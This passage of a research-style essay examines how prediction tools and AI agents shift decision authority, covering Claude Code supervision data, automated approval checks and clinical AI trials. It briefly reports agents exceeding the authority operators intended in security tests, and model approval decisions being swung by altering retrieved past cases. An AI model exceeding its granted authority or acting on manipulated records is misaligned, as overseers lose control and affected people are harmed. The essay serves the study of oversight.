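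The conflict arose over how the company had divided those decisions. In an invented example of the problem, a denim buyer and a knitwear buyer must each buy 100 items. The tool predicts a profit of 20 dollars on each of the first 100 denim items and 15 dollars on each of the next 40. For knitwear, it predicts 20 dollars on each of the first 60 items and only 5 dollars on each item after that.

| | Denim | Knitwear | Projected profit |
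|---|---|---|---|
| Each buyer plans alone | 100 items | 100 items | $3,400 |
| The tool plans for both | 140 items | 60 items | $3,800 |

Neither buyer can find the better plan, because each has to fill her own quota. At the retailer, data scientists and buyers likewise found that the tool projected better results when it planned for a whole team. It could also recommend clothes that fell between departments, such as masculine styles for women.

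The way teams divided the work was partly arbitrary. Most divided it by type of garment, but the British team divided it by use, with separate buyers for evening, casual and work clothes. A data scientist told the researchers that the same tool would almost certainly recommend different stock under the two arrangements. Whoever drew the organization chart had therefore been shaping the recommendations, as an analyst does by setting a threshold, although nobody had thought of the chart that way.

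A tool that plans for both buyers together can always reproduce their two separate plans, so with the same forecasts and no extra constraints, its projected result can never be worse. A better projection therefore does not prove that the retailer would have earned more. The retailer would have had to buy the clothes to find out whether the combined plan sold better.

The data scientists proposed moving the decision up from the buyer to the team. The tool would plan the whole range for plus sizes, and the buyers would review its plans together. They would no longer have individual purchase targets, and their roles might change each season. The team's manager agreed to try it. Everyone involved recognized that removing individual targets would change who answered for a bad decision.

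A year later, the retailer had not reorganized the department, but it had begun to change its database, which filed each garment under the team that bought it. The new version would attach many labels to each item, so that analysts could group clothes by customer or supplier, regardless of which team bought them. One data scientist had left for a company that intended to let an algorithm do the planning for a whole department.

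Buyers gained some independence from the planners. By the end of the study, they were using the tool to plan their stock in meetings without planners. The planners had lost much of their calculation work but said they were busier than ever, partly because they were organizing data. If the retailer moves planning to the team level, individual buyers could lose more authority than they gained.

The data scientists gained a voice in how the department was organized, but the department kept formal authority over its own structure. In an earlier reorganization, the data scientists had wanted to divide the women's department by customers' age, because another analysis had found that age was the best predictor of keep rate. The merchandising executives preferred to divide it by price, and they prevailed.

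### Experience and the willingness to take advice

Staff in the same job can also differ in how much they let a tool influence them. Allen and Choudhury's *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* studied 153 IT support workers at an Indian technology company who resolve "tickets", requests from colleagues to fix a technical problem. The company has more than 7,000 sets of instructions for recurring problems, and finding the right set can take half an hour. A new tool compared the text of a ticket with past tickets and listed the sets of instructions most likely to apply. The worker chose one, checked details such as the server address, and let the software carry it out.

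Each worker was assigned eight tickets, usually the same four problems with the tool and without it. The tool's first suggestion was right about 90 percent of the time. Overall, it made no clear difference, as workers resolved 70 percent of tickets with it and 68 percent without it. The average concealed large differences by experience:

| Years of IT experience | Effect of the tool on tickets resolved | Effect when counting only the first time a worker saw a problem |
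|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | −21 points | −29 points |
| Over 3, up to 6 | +16 points | −1 point |
| Over 6, up to 9 | +20 points | +21 points |
| Over 9 | −5 points | +5 points |

The effects for the most experienced group are small enough to be due to chance. The gain for people with four to six years of experience disappears in the second column, which removes any benefit from having seen the same problem before. The benefit for the next group appears in both comparisons, but that group had only 26 people.

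Workers rejected a correct first suggestion on 14 percent of the tool's tickets and accepted a wrong one on 6 percent. Most of the mistaken rejections were "releases", in which the worker chose none of the instructions and left the ticket for someone to handle manually later. The least and the most experienced workers both released many tickets, apparently for different reasons. The newcomers told the researchers they couldn't judge whether the suggestion was right. They tended to release harder problems, which took their colleagues about nine minutes longer than the ones the newcomers attempted. The veterans released easy and hard problems alike.

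When veterans did act on a ticket, they seem to have used the tool well. Among attempted tickets, more experienced workers were steadily more likely to succeed, though this comparison is less reliable because workers chose which tickets to attempt. Veterans could therefore have added the most to the tool if they had been willing to use it more.

In interviews, they gave two reasons for holding back. They thought they understood the company's connected systems better than the tool did, and they expected to be held responsible for any damage. A worker with 13 years of experience said, "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook." Another worried that the instructions might bring down an important server, a risk he thought a junior colleague would never consider.

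Albright argues that in Kentucky, by contrast, fear of blame made judges more willing to follow a recommendation. The difference may be whether the organization accepts the recommendation as an excuse. The IT veterans apparently did not expect a recommendation to protect them if they ran a script and a server failed. An employer that wants experienced staff to use a tool may therefore need to decide who is responsible for the tool's mistakes, as well as improve its accuracy.

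The experiment could not show whether the veterans were too cautious. It counted every resolved ticket as a success, but the veterans feared that a fix might break something else. It also counted a released ticket as a failure, although in normal work someone would resolve it after some delay. The organizers had made sure that every list of suggestions included the right instructions. Allen and Choudhury suggest that showing the tool's reasoning and giving veterans more control over its actions would reduce their reluctance, but did not test either change.

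### Factories and their headquarters

Studies of single organizations can show how influence moves, but not which direction is most common. Labro, Lang and Omartian (2023), in *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority*, looked for a general pattern in confidential Census Bureau data on more than 25,000 American factories. Predictive analytics is the use of statistical models to forecast such things as demand, production or staffing needs. Factories that used it more left fewer decisions to their local managers and spent less on managers' pay.

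The Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor*, a summary of an earlier version, says the researchers measured delegation by a plant's authority over hiring, promotions, pay, advertising, prices, new products and investment in equipment. Labro's explanation is that data act as "a substitute for the private informational advantage of the plant manager". A headquarters that can forecast local demand has less need to ask the person who knows the local customers. The credit experiment by Costello and colleagues fits this account, since lenders' discretion stopped reducing risk where the machine already had plenty of public data about a customer.

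*Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, a 2019 working paper from the same project, found that headquarters also gained control over which data to gather. Headquarters set more accurate targets for the factories, and employees knew more about those targets. Bonuses, promotions and firings depended more on measured performance, even for plant managers. According to the Kenan Institute, the researchers had expected incentive pay to weaken as those managers lost authority over their plants.

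These findings are correlations. A company that wants tighter control over its plants may buy analytics for that purpose, and a new chief executive may centralize decisions and modernize the software at the same time. In either case, removing the software would not return the decisions to the plants. People at headquarters also chose to centralize, when they could have sent the same forecasts to plant managers and let them decide.

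*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2014) offers a theory of when technology moves decisions up or down a hierarchy, which it treats as a way to pass hard problems to people who know more. Technology that makes information easier to get lets people lower down solve more problems themselves. Technology that makes communication easier lets them ask for instructions more often, so they need to know less and their superiors decide more. Among American and European manufacturers, planning and design software was associated with more autonomy for plant managers and workers, while internal data networks were associated with less.

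Predictive analytics can increase the influence of either plant managers or headquarters. A plant manager who sees a forecast of next month's orders can set her own production schedule with more confidence, but if the software sends the plant's data to headquarters and produces the forecast there, headquarters can set the schedule for her. Labro and colleagues' results suggest that the second use was more common in American factories between 2010 and 2015, though predictive analytics doesn't have to be used that way.

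In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson used job postings and résumés to study American firms that invested in AI before the spread of generative AI. They found that these firms moved toward a larger share of junior employees and smaller shares of middle managers and senior staff. This flatter hierarchy may mean that junior employees decide more, or that a few people at the top now direct them through software without managers in between, but we can't tell which from job titles.

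### What a survey about authority can miss

Surveys can cover far more organizations than an observer can visit, but their questions have to be simple. Wladawsky-Berger (2021) quotes one that the Census Bureau added to its 2015 survey of factories: "How frequently does this establishment typically rely on predictive analytics". The law requires factories to respond, and the survey collected data on more than 30,000 of them. More than 70 percent had adopted predictive analytics to some degree by 2010. That figure can include a factory that checks a sales forecast once a year as well as one that schedules every shift by algorithm. Since the question was new in 2015, factories presumably answered for 2010 from memory.

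Survey questions about authority can miss shifts in influence because people tend to answer them by describing formal authority. Suppose a survey asks a plant manager who sets her prices. In the first year, headquarters suggests prices and she changes half of them. Five years later, headquarters sends her a model's prices and she approves them all. She can truthfully answer "I do" both times, so the survey will record no centralization.

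The survey could also record a loss of authority that the plants had not experienced. This could happen if a company began requiring headquarters to approve every equipment purchase, but headquarters approved whatever the plants proposed. Reported delegation in the factories Labro and colleagues studied could therefore overstate or understate how much real authority moved to headquarters.

A survey would have missed the change at the Dutch police station. The managers would have said throughout that they decided where patrols went. They would also have said that they used predictive software, even after the intelligence officers had mostly abandoned it. Neither answer would have identified the people who had gained influence.

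A company could check such answers against its own records if it kept the price each plant proposed, the price headquarters recommended and the price customers paid. It could then count whose price prevailed when the plant and headquarters differed, and see whether prices change more when a plant gets a new manager or when headquarters revises its model.

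## Measuring how people supervise generative AI agents

The price a plant sets is a single decision, so a company can compare it with the price headquarters recommended. A generative AI agent's work is harder to compare this way because it can involve dozens of steps, such as searching files, writing code, running tests and sending messages. A person may check every step, a few of them or only the result.

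### Forty steps and one unnoticed choice

Suppose an insurer asks an agent to fix a fault that sends some renewal letters to customers' old addresses. At the sixth step, the agent finds that it could either correct the outdated records or make the letter program look up addresses in another database. It chooses the other database and finishes the job in 40 steps. The table compares an employee who approves each step in advance with one who lets the agent run and watches part of its work.

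| | Approving each step | Letting the agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the agent took | 40 | 40 |
| Steps the employee approved in advance | 38 | 0 |
| Steps the employee rejected | 2 | 0 |
| Interruptions to correct the agent | 0 | 1 |
| Finished results the employee sent back | 0 | 1 |
| Steps that nobody reviewed | 0, if the employee read every request | Up to 40 |

The employee who reviewed each step overrode 5 percent of them. The employee who let the agent run overrode no steps but rejected the first of two finished results, so an analyst could report that employee's override rate as zero percent of steps or 50 percent of results.

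Neither column shows who chose the repair. The employee who approved each step saw a request to open another database among 40 similar requests, and may not have noticed that it settled how the insurer would fix the fault. An investigator would have to find the few steps that determined the rest and check whether a person saw the alternatives. The log also doesn't reliably show which steps people reviewed, because software can record a click on "approve" but not whether anyone read the request. After dozens of harmless requests, an employee may start to approve them as automatically as doctors dismiss medication alerts.

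### What Anthropic found in its own product

The most detailed figures on supervision come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions, some with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and others with agents that customers had built on its models. For Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions, which they divided into turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

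At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic attributes the increase in both automatic approval and interruption to a change in how people supervise, although the first suggests less supervision and the second suggests more. New users who check every action in advance can reject a bad one at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. They have replaced approval in advance with Aghion and Tirole's weaker right to overrule after the fact.

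The switch to automatic approval could explain part of the rise in interruptions, even if experienced users are no more watchful than before. To explain the whole rise, assuming sessions of both kinds have the same number of turns, users would have to interrupt 21 percent of turns under automatic approval and only 1 percent otherwise. The average would then be 5 percent with 20 percent of sessions on automatic approval (0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1) and 9 percent with 40 percent (0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 1). A 20-point gap between the two methods seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also watch more closely or give the agent harder work. Anthropic found that people interrupt more on complex tasks.

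The Decoder, a technology news site, gave the interruptions less weight, stressing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even they leave about 91 percent of turns uninterrupted. Many interruptions also aren't corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrected something in 32 percent of cases and changed the requirements in 5 percent. In 17 percent, they stepped in because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Others stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context, make corrections or change the requirements in only about 3 percent of turns.

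People could still be intervening often enough, if they do so in the turns where something important goes wrong. The figures don't show whether they do, because they count interventions and not the mistakes that people missed. A company could test this by placing harmless errors in a sample of agent tasks, randomly assigning staff to approve each step or let the agent run, and counting how many errors each group catches before the work takes effect.

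The comparison by experience also mixes people who changed with people who were different from the start. It covers only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Some of these heavy users may have trusted the agent from the beginning, and more cautious users may have quit before they had enough sessions to count as experienced.

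Over time, some people have also let Claude work for longer without stopping it. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in the fall of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The increase was steady across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that users' habits and more ambitious tasks contributed to it along with better models. These long turns then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled and people returned from their holidays. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

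### When the agent decides whether to ask

Claude also stopped on its own to consult the user, and on complex tasks it did this more often than people interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic treats these stops as an important kind of oversight, though it notes that Claude may ask needless questions or fail to ask at the right moments.

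Agents stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 percent of stops. Such a question would have let the insurer's employee decide on a step that otherwise went unnoticed. But the agent would have written the options, and the employee would probably never have considered a third repair that it left out. Park's point about managers' options applies here too. In another 11 percent of stops, the agent asked for approval or confirmation.

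An agent that chooses when to ask is applying an escalation rule to its own work. As with Utah's prescription system, an organization can check this rule only by reviewing cases where the agent did not ask.

People were less involved in the harder tasks done by customers' own agents. When the task was as simple as editing a line of code, 87 percent of the agent's actions had some form of visible human involvement. For complex tasks such as writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, the figure was 67 percent. Complex tasks have more steps, so checking every step takes longer, and experienced users may also be more likely to take on these tasks.

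Across all of these customers' tasks, a person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of actions. Only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000 of the 998,481 actions sampled, appeared irreversible. Even when an action can be reversed, someone has to notice the problem first. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where tests can catch some errors quickly. Sales and finance each accounted for no more than a few percent, so the averages are weak evidence about supervision there.

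Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it benefits commercially if customers conclude that they can safely give agents more freedom. Claude made the classifications, and privacy limits kept the researchers from checking them against the underlying data. The researchers also could not see reviews done after an agent had finished, so customers may supervise more than the researchers measured. Agents built on other companies' models may differ.

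Outside researchers have since studied conversations with Claude and found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of them and usually adapted what Claude produced, according to Anthropic's summary of their work. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes what appears to be the same project, in which three independent groups examined roughly 250,000 conversations and found that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks. The two findings are compatible because a manager can set the direction by asking for a plan to cut delivery costs, and then adopt a plan whose main choices all came from Claude.

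### Replacing the user's approval with an automated check

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that "auto mode" had become the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Claude looks for another approach when an action is blocked. An October update made auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of those plans. Anthropic reports that, in its own tests, the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did.

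That result is plausible if users approve most requests without reading them, in which case they had not been using some of the authority they gave up. But catching dangerous commands is only part of supervision. Changing where the insurer's letter program finds addresses might be safe and still be the wrong repair, for instance if the other database is about to be closed down. An employee who reads each request might notice this, while a check for risky actions would let the change through.

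Whoever defines "risky" now determines which actions go ahead, much like the analysts who set a credit threshold. Where auto mode is the default, the vendor mainly sets that definition, though it said it would email the administrators of large business customers before switching their organizations over. The share of sessions using automatic approval was some indication of trust when manual approval was the default, because people had to choose to switch. Once automatic checking is the default, a high share may show only that people left the setting alone.

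Supervisors may have little time to reconsider such settings when agents are part of their ordinary work. Average use was 20 hours a week, according to a later Anthropic report based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. At that rate, supervisors would find it hard to keep reading every request in advance.

A permission setting also shows only what an organization meant to allow. In security tests in 2026, agents exceeded the authority their operators had intended to give them, so an investigator needs a log of an agent's actions as well as a list of its permissions.

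### Who wrote the code and who chose the approach

Companies often describe the growth of AI agents by how much code the agents write, which is a weak measure of who decides. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, a pull request is a proposal to change a project's code, which someone can examine before adding it. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that AI agents started over 40 percent of pull requests on the site in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the 40 percent measures initiation. Measuring ratification would require data on who accepted the proposals, how many they turned down and how closely they looked.

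Google says AI generated 75 percent of its new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and that human developers then reviewed it (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). Those developers can refuse a change, but how much authority they exercise depends on how often they do so and whether they have time to work out what the code does.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. It also found that AI was automating some of the work but that "humans remain involved". By September, 91.3 percent of the lab's code changes were written mainly by AI, while about 88 percent of changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

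Both percentages can be high because writing code and directing the work are different activities. If they refer to the same changes, at least 79 percent of those changes were mainly written by AI and also needed a person's help. A newspaper could truthfully report either that AI writes nearly all of the lab's code or that people are involved in nearly all of it.

The definition of steering is less clear. The 88 percent is the share of changes left after excluding the 11.9 percent that the lab classed as fully autonomous. A change was autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* ("AI Has Started 'Self-Improving': Are We Really Finished?", 2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. Huxiu describes the human part of the other changes as setting the direction, making repeated corrections or rewriting core parts of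 the code. All of these would count as steering or contributing, but they involve very different amounts of authority.

Counting rounds of instruction can give the wrong answer about who chose the approach. Suppose an engineer writes a three-page design that specifies every important choice, and the agent carries it out. That change would count as autonomous because it took only one round. Another engineer asks an agent to make a program faster. The agent chooses the method, and the engineer then tells it to continue, to fix a failing test and to tidy up the comments. That change would count as steered by a human because it took four rounds.

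A more useful record would show who first proposed the approach the team used, whether anyone considered an alternative, and whether the engineer changed the approach or only the details. The lab could work this out for a random sample of changes by reading the instructions alongside the finished code. Asking engineers for their preferred approach before they see the agent's would also help.

The lab's chief later credited AI with a larger role in its progress. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on November 29, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Here the term means AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. His statement may reflect changes since September or a looser standard than the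 October report's. Either way, an AI system can contribute a great deal to a project while people choose its goals and methods. The State of AI summarizes a report by Anthropic in which Claude still falls short at choosing goals, and people continue to direct and review the work.

### Support staff, programmers and product developers

Most evidence from workplaces outside the AI companies concerns assistants that make suggestions and leave the action to a person. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an assistant gradually. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and the worker could send, edit or ignore them. Workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, with the largest gains among less experienced and less skilled workers.

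Workers followed about 38 percent of the assistant's suggestions. The researchers counted a suggestion as followed if the worker copied it or typed something very similar, so the figure includes replies that workers would have written anyway. It also leaves out suggestions that influenced a reply without supplying the words. Longer-serving staff at first followed fewer suggestions than newcomers, but adherence rose in both groups over the following months. That is some evidence of growing reliance, though workers may also have learned to write more like the assistant, which would raise the measured rate even if they deferred to it no more than before.

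Workers seem to have learned from the assistant. When it was temporarily unavailable, those who had used it remained more productive than they had been before its introduction. It therefore affected conversations in which it suggested nothing, an effect that comparing replies with and without suggestions would miss. The assistant had learned from past conversations, especially those of the best performers, so some of its apparent influence came from skilled colleagues. Customers also asked for a manager less often. Workers using the assistant handled problems that used to go to someone more senior, although the company had not changed anyone's formal authority.

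Programmers with long experience of their own projects were more selective. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 developers. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's code suggestions and often reworked those they kept. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, perhaps partly because they spent time checking and correcting its output. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so neither figure describes current tools. The study does show that people can keep control over the result if they spend considerable time on it, which a firm that rewards speed may not allow.

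*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on authority between colleagues at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In it, 776 professionals developed product ideas for their own business units, either alone or in pairs of one person from research and one from the commercial side. The researchers randomly gave some of them a generative AI assistant. People who worked alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it.

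When working alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, both groups' proposals were more balanced. A commercial manager who once needed a researcher's help with a proposal might now write it without them, and the researcher would lose an early chance to object or redirect the product. Pairs without AI tended to produce proposals that were clearly technical or clearly commercial, which suggests that one partner often dominated. Pairs with AI produced a more even mix, so the AI may have reduced the dominant partner's influence.

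Both changes concern the proposal stage. The participants did not decide which products the company would launch, and a research department that no longer helps draft ideas could still block those ideas later. To find out whether the department lost real authority, Procter & Gamble would have to track the proposals and see whether the department's objections still changed or stopped as many of them as before.

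## Judging whether evidence from prediction tools applies to agents

Few studies have followed AI agents inside ordinary organizations, so anyone adopting one must rely partly on evidence about older tools that scored defendants, borrowers or mammograms. Most of those studies had four things in common. The software made one recommendation per case. The decision-maker chose from a short list of actions, such as a signature bond or cash bail. A named person signed the decision. Researchers could later check an outcome for at least some cases.

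Whether these conditions hold for an agent depends on its task:

| | Drafting a contract | Changing software | Handling a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation per case | No, every clause is a choice | No, every step can be a choice | Yes, if the agent only proposes a remedy |
| Short list of actions | No | No | Partly: refund, replace or refuse, but the wording is open |
| Outcome that someone can check | Only if a dispute arises, perhaps years later | Partly: tests catch some faults quickly, but a poor design may take months to show | Partly: some customers leave a rating |
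| Named person who signs | Yes | Usually, unless the agent can release code itself | Often not |

Handling complaints is most similar to the tasks in the older studies, but its outcomes are still hard to observe. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a trial of an AI assistant at Alibaba, 5,940 customer-service workers handled about 2.56 million chats and received about 390,000 ratings, or roughly 15 per 100 chats. The ratings measure whether customers were pleased, not whether the company owed them refunds.

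If a condition that held in studies of prediction tools is missing when an organization uses agents, that matters only for the findings that depended on it. For example, the effect of blame on a judge depends on someone signing the decision, but not on having a short list of actions to choose from.

### Doctors using language models

Agents differ from prediction tools in both the technology and the kind of task. Trials in which doctors use a language model for a diagnosis help separate the effects of these two differences, because the technology is new but the doctor still answers a defined question.

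An older finding is that people add value when they have private information. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76 percent for those who could use GPT-4 and 74 percent for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a more structured collaboration. Clinicians scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82 percent when they saw it second, and 75 percent with their usual resources. The AI alone scored 87 or 90 percent (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly different from either group with AI.

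The doctors and the model had read the same text, so the doctors had no private information about the patient and apparently little to add. An agent that can search an organization's email and files puts its human reviewer in a similar position for anything written down. If the loan officer had mentioned the courier's pharmacy contract in an email, an agent could have found it.

A written case leaves out much of what a doctor would learn by meeting the patient, and someone has already picked out the facts that matter. The Chinese loan officers learned about a borrower's son or a finished renovation in half-hour meetings, and an agent could read about those things only after a person had asked and taken notes. People's advantage over an agent therefore shrinks to what they learn before anyone records it, and it could shrink further if the agent also conducts the interview.

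Another older finding is that people often resist recommendations, but much of that resistance came from tools that gave poor advice, such as irrelevant medication alerts, so better advice might end it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues provide a good test of this in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. In 2025, they randomly gave about half of 103 clinical officers in Kenya a language model that checked their electronic notes during consultations. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The model showed a red alert when it classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful.

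Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent. Yet officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent, and not at all in 23.2 percent. The experts considered 71.6 percent of the officers' decisions about the advice unjustified. Weak tools therefore can't explain all resistance. The officers may have been short of time, since the median consultation lasted 11 minutes, or may have known something about the patient that wasn't in the notes.

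Other doctors accept wrong AI advice too readily. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations, which lowered their accuracy by 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only those three cases, accuracy on them fell by about 28 points.

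People follow bad advice from prediction tools as well as from language models. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent, and even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but nothing in these trials suggests that people defer more to a language model than to an older kind of tool.

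The override rate is also hard to apply to agents because it depends on whether partial adherence counts as an override. In the Kenyan data, the rate is 23 percent if only complete refusals count and 80.5 percent if partial adherence counts too. A judge choosing between two kinds of bail can't partly follow a recommendation, but a lawyer editing an agent's draft contract will nearly always keep some of it and change the rest. The Kenyan experts found 716 decisions unjustified, but officers had rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases. Counting only refusals would therefore have missed at least 484 of the unjustified decisions, where officers followed the advice at least partly.

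An organization could still use the measure for parts of a task that have a definite answer. A company might ask its lawyer to record the liability limit and notice period she wants before she sees the agent's draft, then count how often her choices end up in the final contract. This would work for those two clauses, but whoever selected them would have decided which parts of the contract matter.

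### Liability, options and escalation

In the older studies, people's willingness to follow a recommendation depended partly on whether doing so would protect them from blame. The same should be true when people use agents, as long as a person is held responsible for the result. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports a 2025 speech by Adam Rodman, a physician who studies clinical AI. Rodman wants doctors to supervise AI from a greater distance instead of controlling each decision. He named liability as the biggest obstacle, because it now rests "all with the individual provider".

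The direction of the effect is less certain. Kentucky's bail recommendation had the legislature's authority behind it, whereas a manager who explains that an agent drafted the contract may look careless. People also can't worry about blame for a choice they never noticed, such as one of forty steps an agent took. Liability could therefore lead staff to check an agent's work more closely, accept it more readily or avoid using the agent, depending on how their employer has treated people whose agents made mistakes.

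Whoever sets a tool's options also seems likely to influence decisions when the tool is an agent. When immigration officials removed "release" from their software's possible recommendations, releases fell by about half. With a language model, the vendor's training can have a similar effect. Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options, one of which fitted the values that vendors train into their models, such as safety or honesty. In one dilemma, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing while it monitors the levels or halt production to find the source.

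Park put each dilemma to four models 50 times, first neutrally and then with added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. If a model chose the value-consistent option at least half the time without pressure, he checked whether the pressure made it choose the other option more than half the time.

| Model | Combinations of dilemma and pressure | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before alignment training | 30 | 20 (67%) |
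| Llama 3.1 after alignment training | 57 | 5 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 60 | 15 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 1 (2%) |

He explains the pattern with a measure of how far a model must move from its normal behavior before its advice reverses. If the model normally picks an option with probability p, the minimum distance is ½ ln[1 / (4p(1 − p))]. The distance is 0.51 when p is 90 percent and 1.61 when p is 99 percent, so advice that is almost always the same is much harder to reverse. The Llama model's rankings of stakeholders also shifted a lot. Shareholders came first 69 percent of the time before training and 28 percent afterwards, while customers rose from 8 to 42 percent.

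The experiment shows that a vendor can make some advice hard to obtain. Because Park supplied both options, the experiment doesn't test his claim that a model gains real authority by drafting the options. A model that still recommends halting food production during a financial crisis may be giving good advice.

People inside the organization who maintain the records an agent reads could also change its decisions without changing its instructions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave models past cases to consult when deciding on requests under fictional policies. Changing the recorded outcomes of those cases moved the models' approval decisions by 31 to 54 percentage points, depending on the model.

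A language model's user can ask for another option in a single sentence, whereas the immigration officers could not add a recommendation to their software. This makes the designers' control over the options easier to get around, but only for users who suspect that an option is missing and have time to ask.

Escalation rules may be harder to inspect when a language model applies them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the Kenyan assistant, describes three levels: green for no action, yellow for advice and red for cases that require review. The model chooses the color by interpreting the notes, so a clinic can learn how it assigns colors only by checking a sample of each. By contrast, anyone could read the rule in Sweden's mammography trial, which assigned a second radiologist when the score was 10. At Alibaba, customers talked to a chatbot first and reached a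 worker by asking for one, so staff never heard from those who gave up without asking.

The Kenyan trial also gives reason to doubt how much escalation matters. Officers often did not fully follow the red alerts they saw, and treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients with the assistant and 2.0 percent without it. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated 23 percent lower odds of failure with the assistant, with a plausible range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Escalating a case evidently doesn't determine what the reviewer will do. But a green case gets no review at all, so a rule still affects the cases it holds back more than those it escalates.

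### Agents that frame the question

A risk score is the answer to a question that someone asked, such as how likely a borrower is to default. An agent can take over all of what Fama and Jensen call initiation by framing the question, gathering the evidence and writing the summary that its reviewer reads.

Suppose a customer tells a furniture retailer that her wardrobe arrived late and that its door fell off and nearly hit her child. An agent treats this as a complaint about delivery. It checks the courier's records and writes, "Two days late. Policy allows a 20-dollar credit." The supervisor approves the credit. She knows that the supplier recently changed its hinges, but the summary doesn't mention the door, so she has no reason to use that knowledge. Although she had the final say and useful private information, the agent settled the case when it decided what the complaint was about.

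Omissions like this seem to be a realistic risk. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave agents open instructions in four simulated public services, such as "have a look at the proposals", and let them choose what to do next. The main problems were work the agents left out and documents that contradicted the records; agents rarely acted outside their mandate. Permission limits and approval prompts are designed for that rarer problem, since they apply to what an agent does and not to what it omits.

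Reviewers may also find it hard to resist evidence that an agent has selected. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system that searches medical texts, judges whether it has found enough, searches again if necessary, and answers with citations. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw the system's answer and sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the system was wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the system's answer, and in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

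These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign convincing citations, so a physician who already doubted her own answer may have judged the system's sources more favorably. Still, the result suggests that showing sources is a weak safeguard when the system being checked chooses them.

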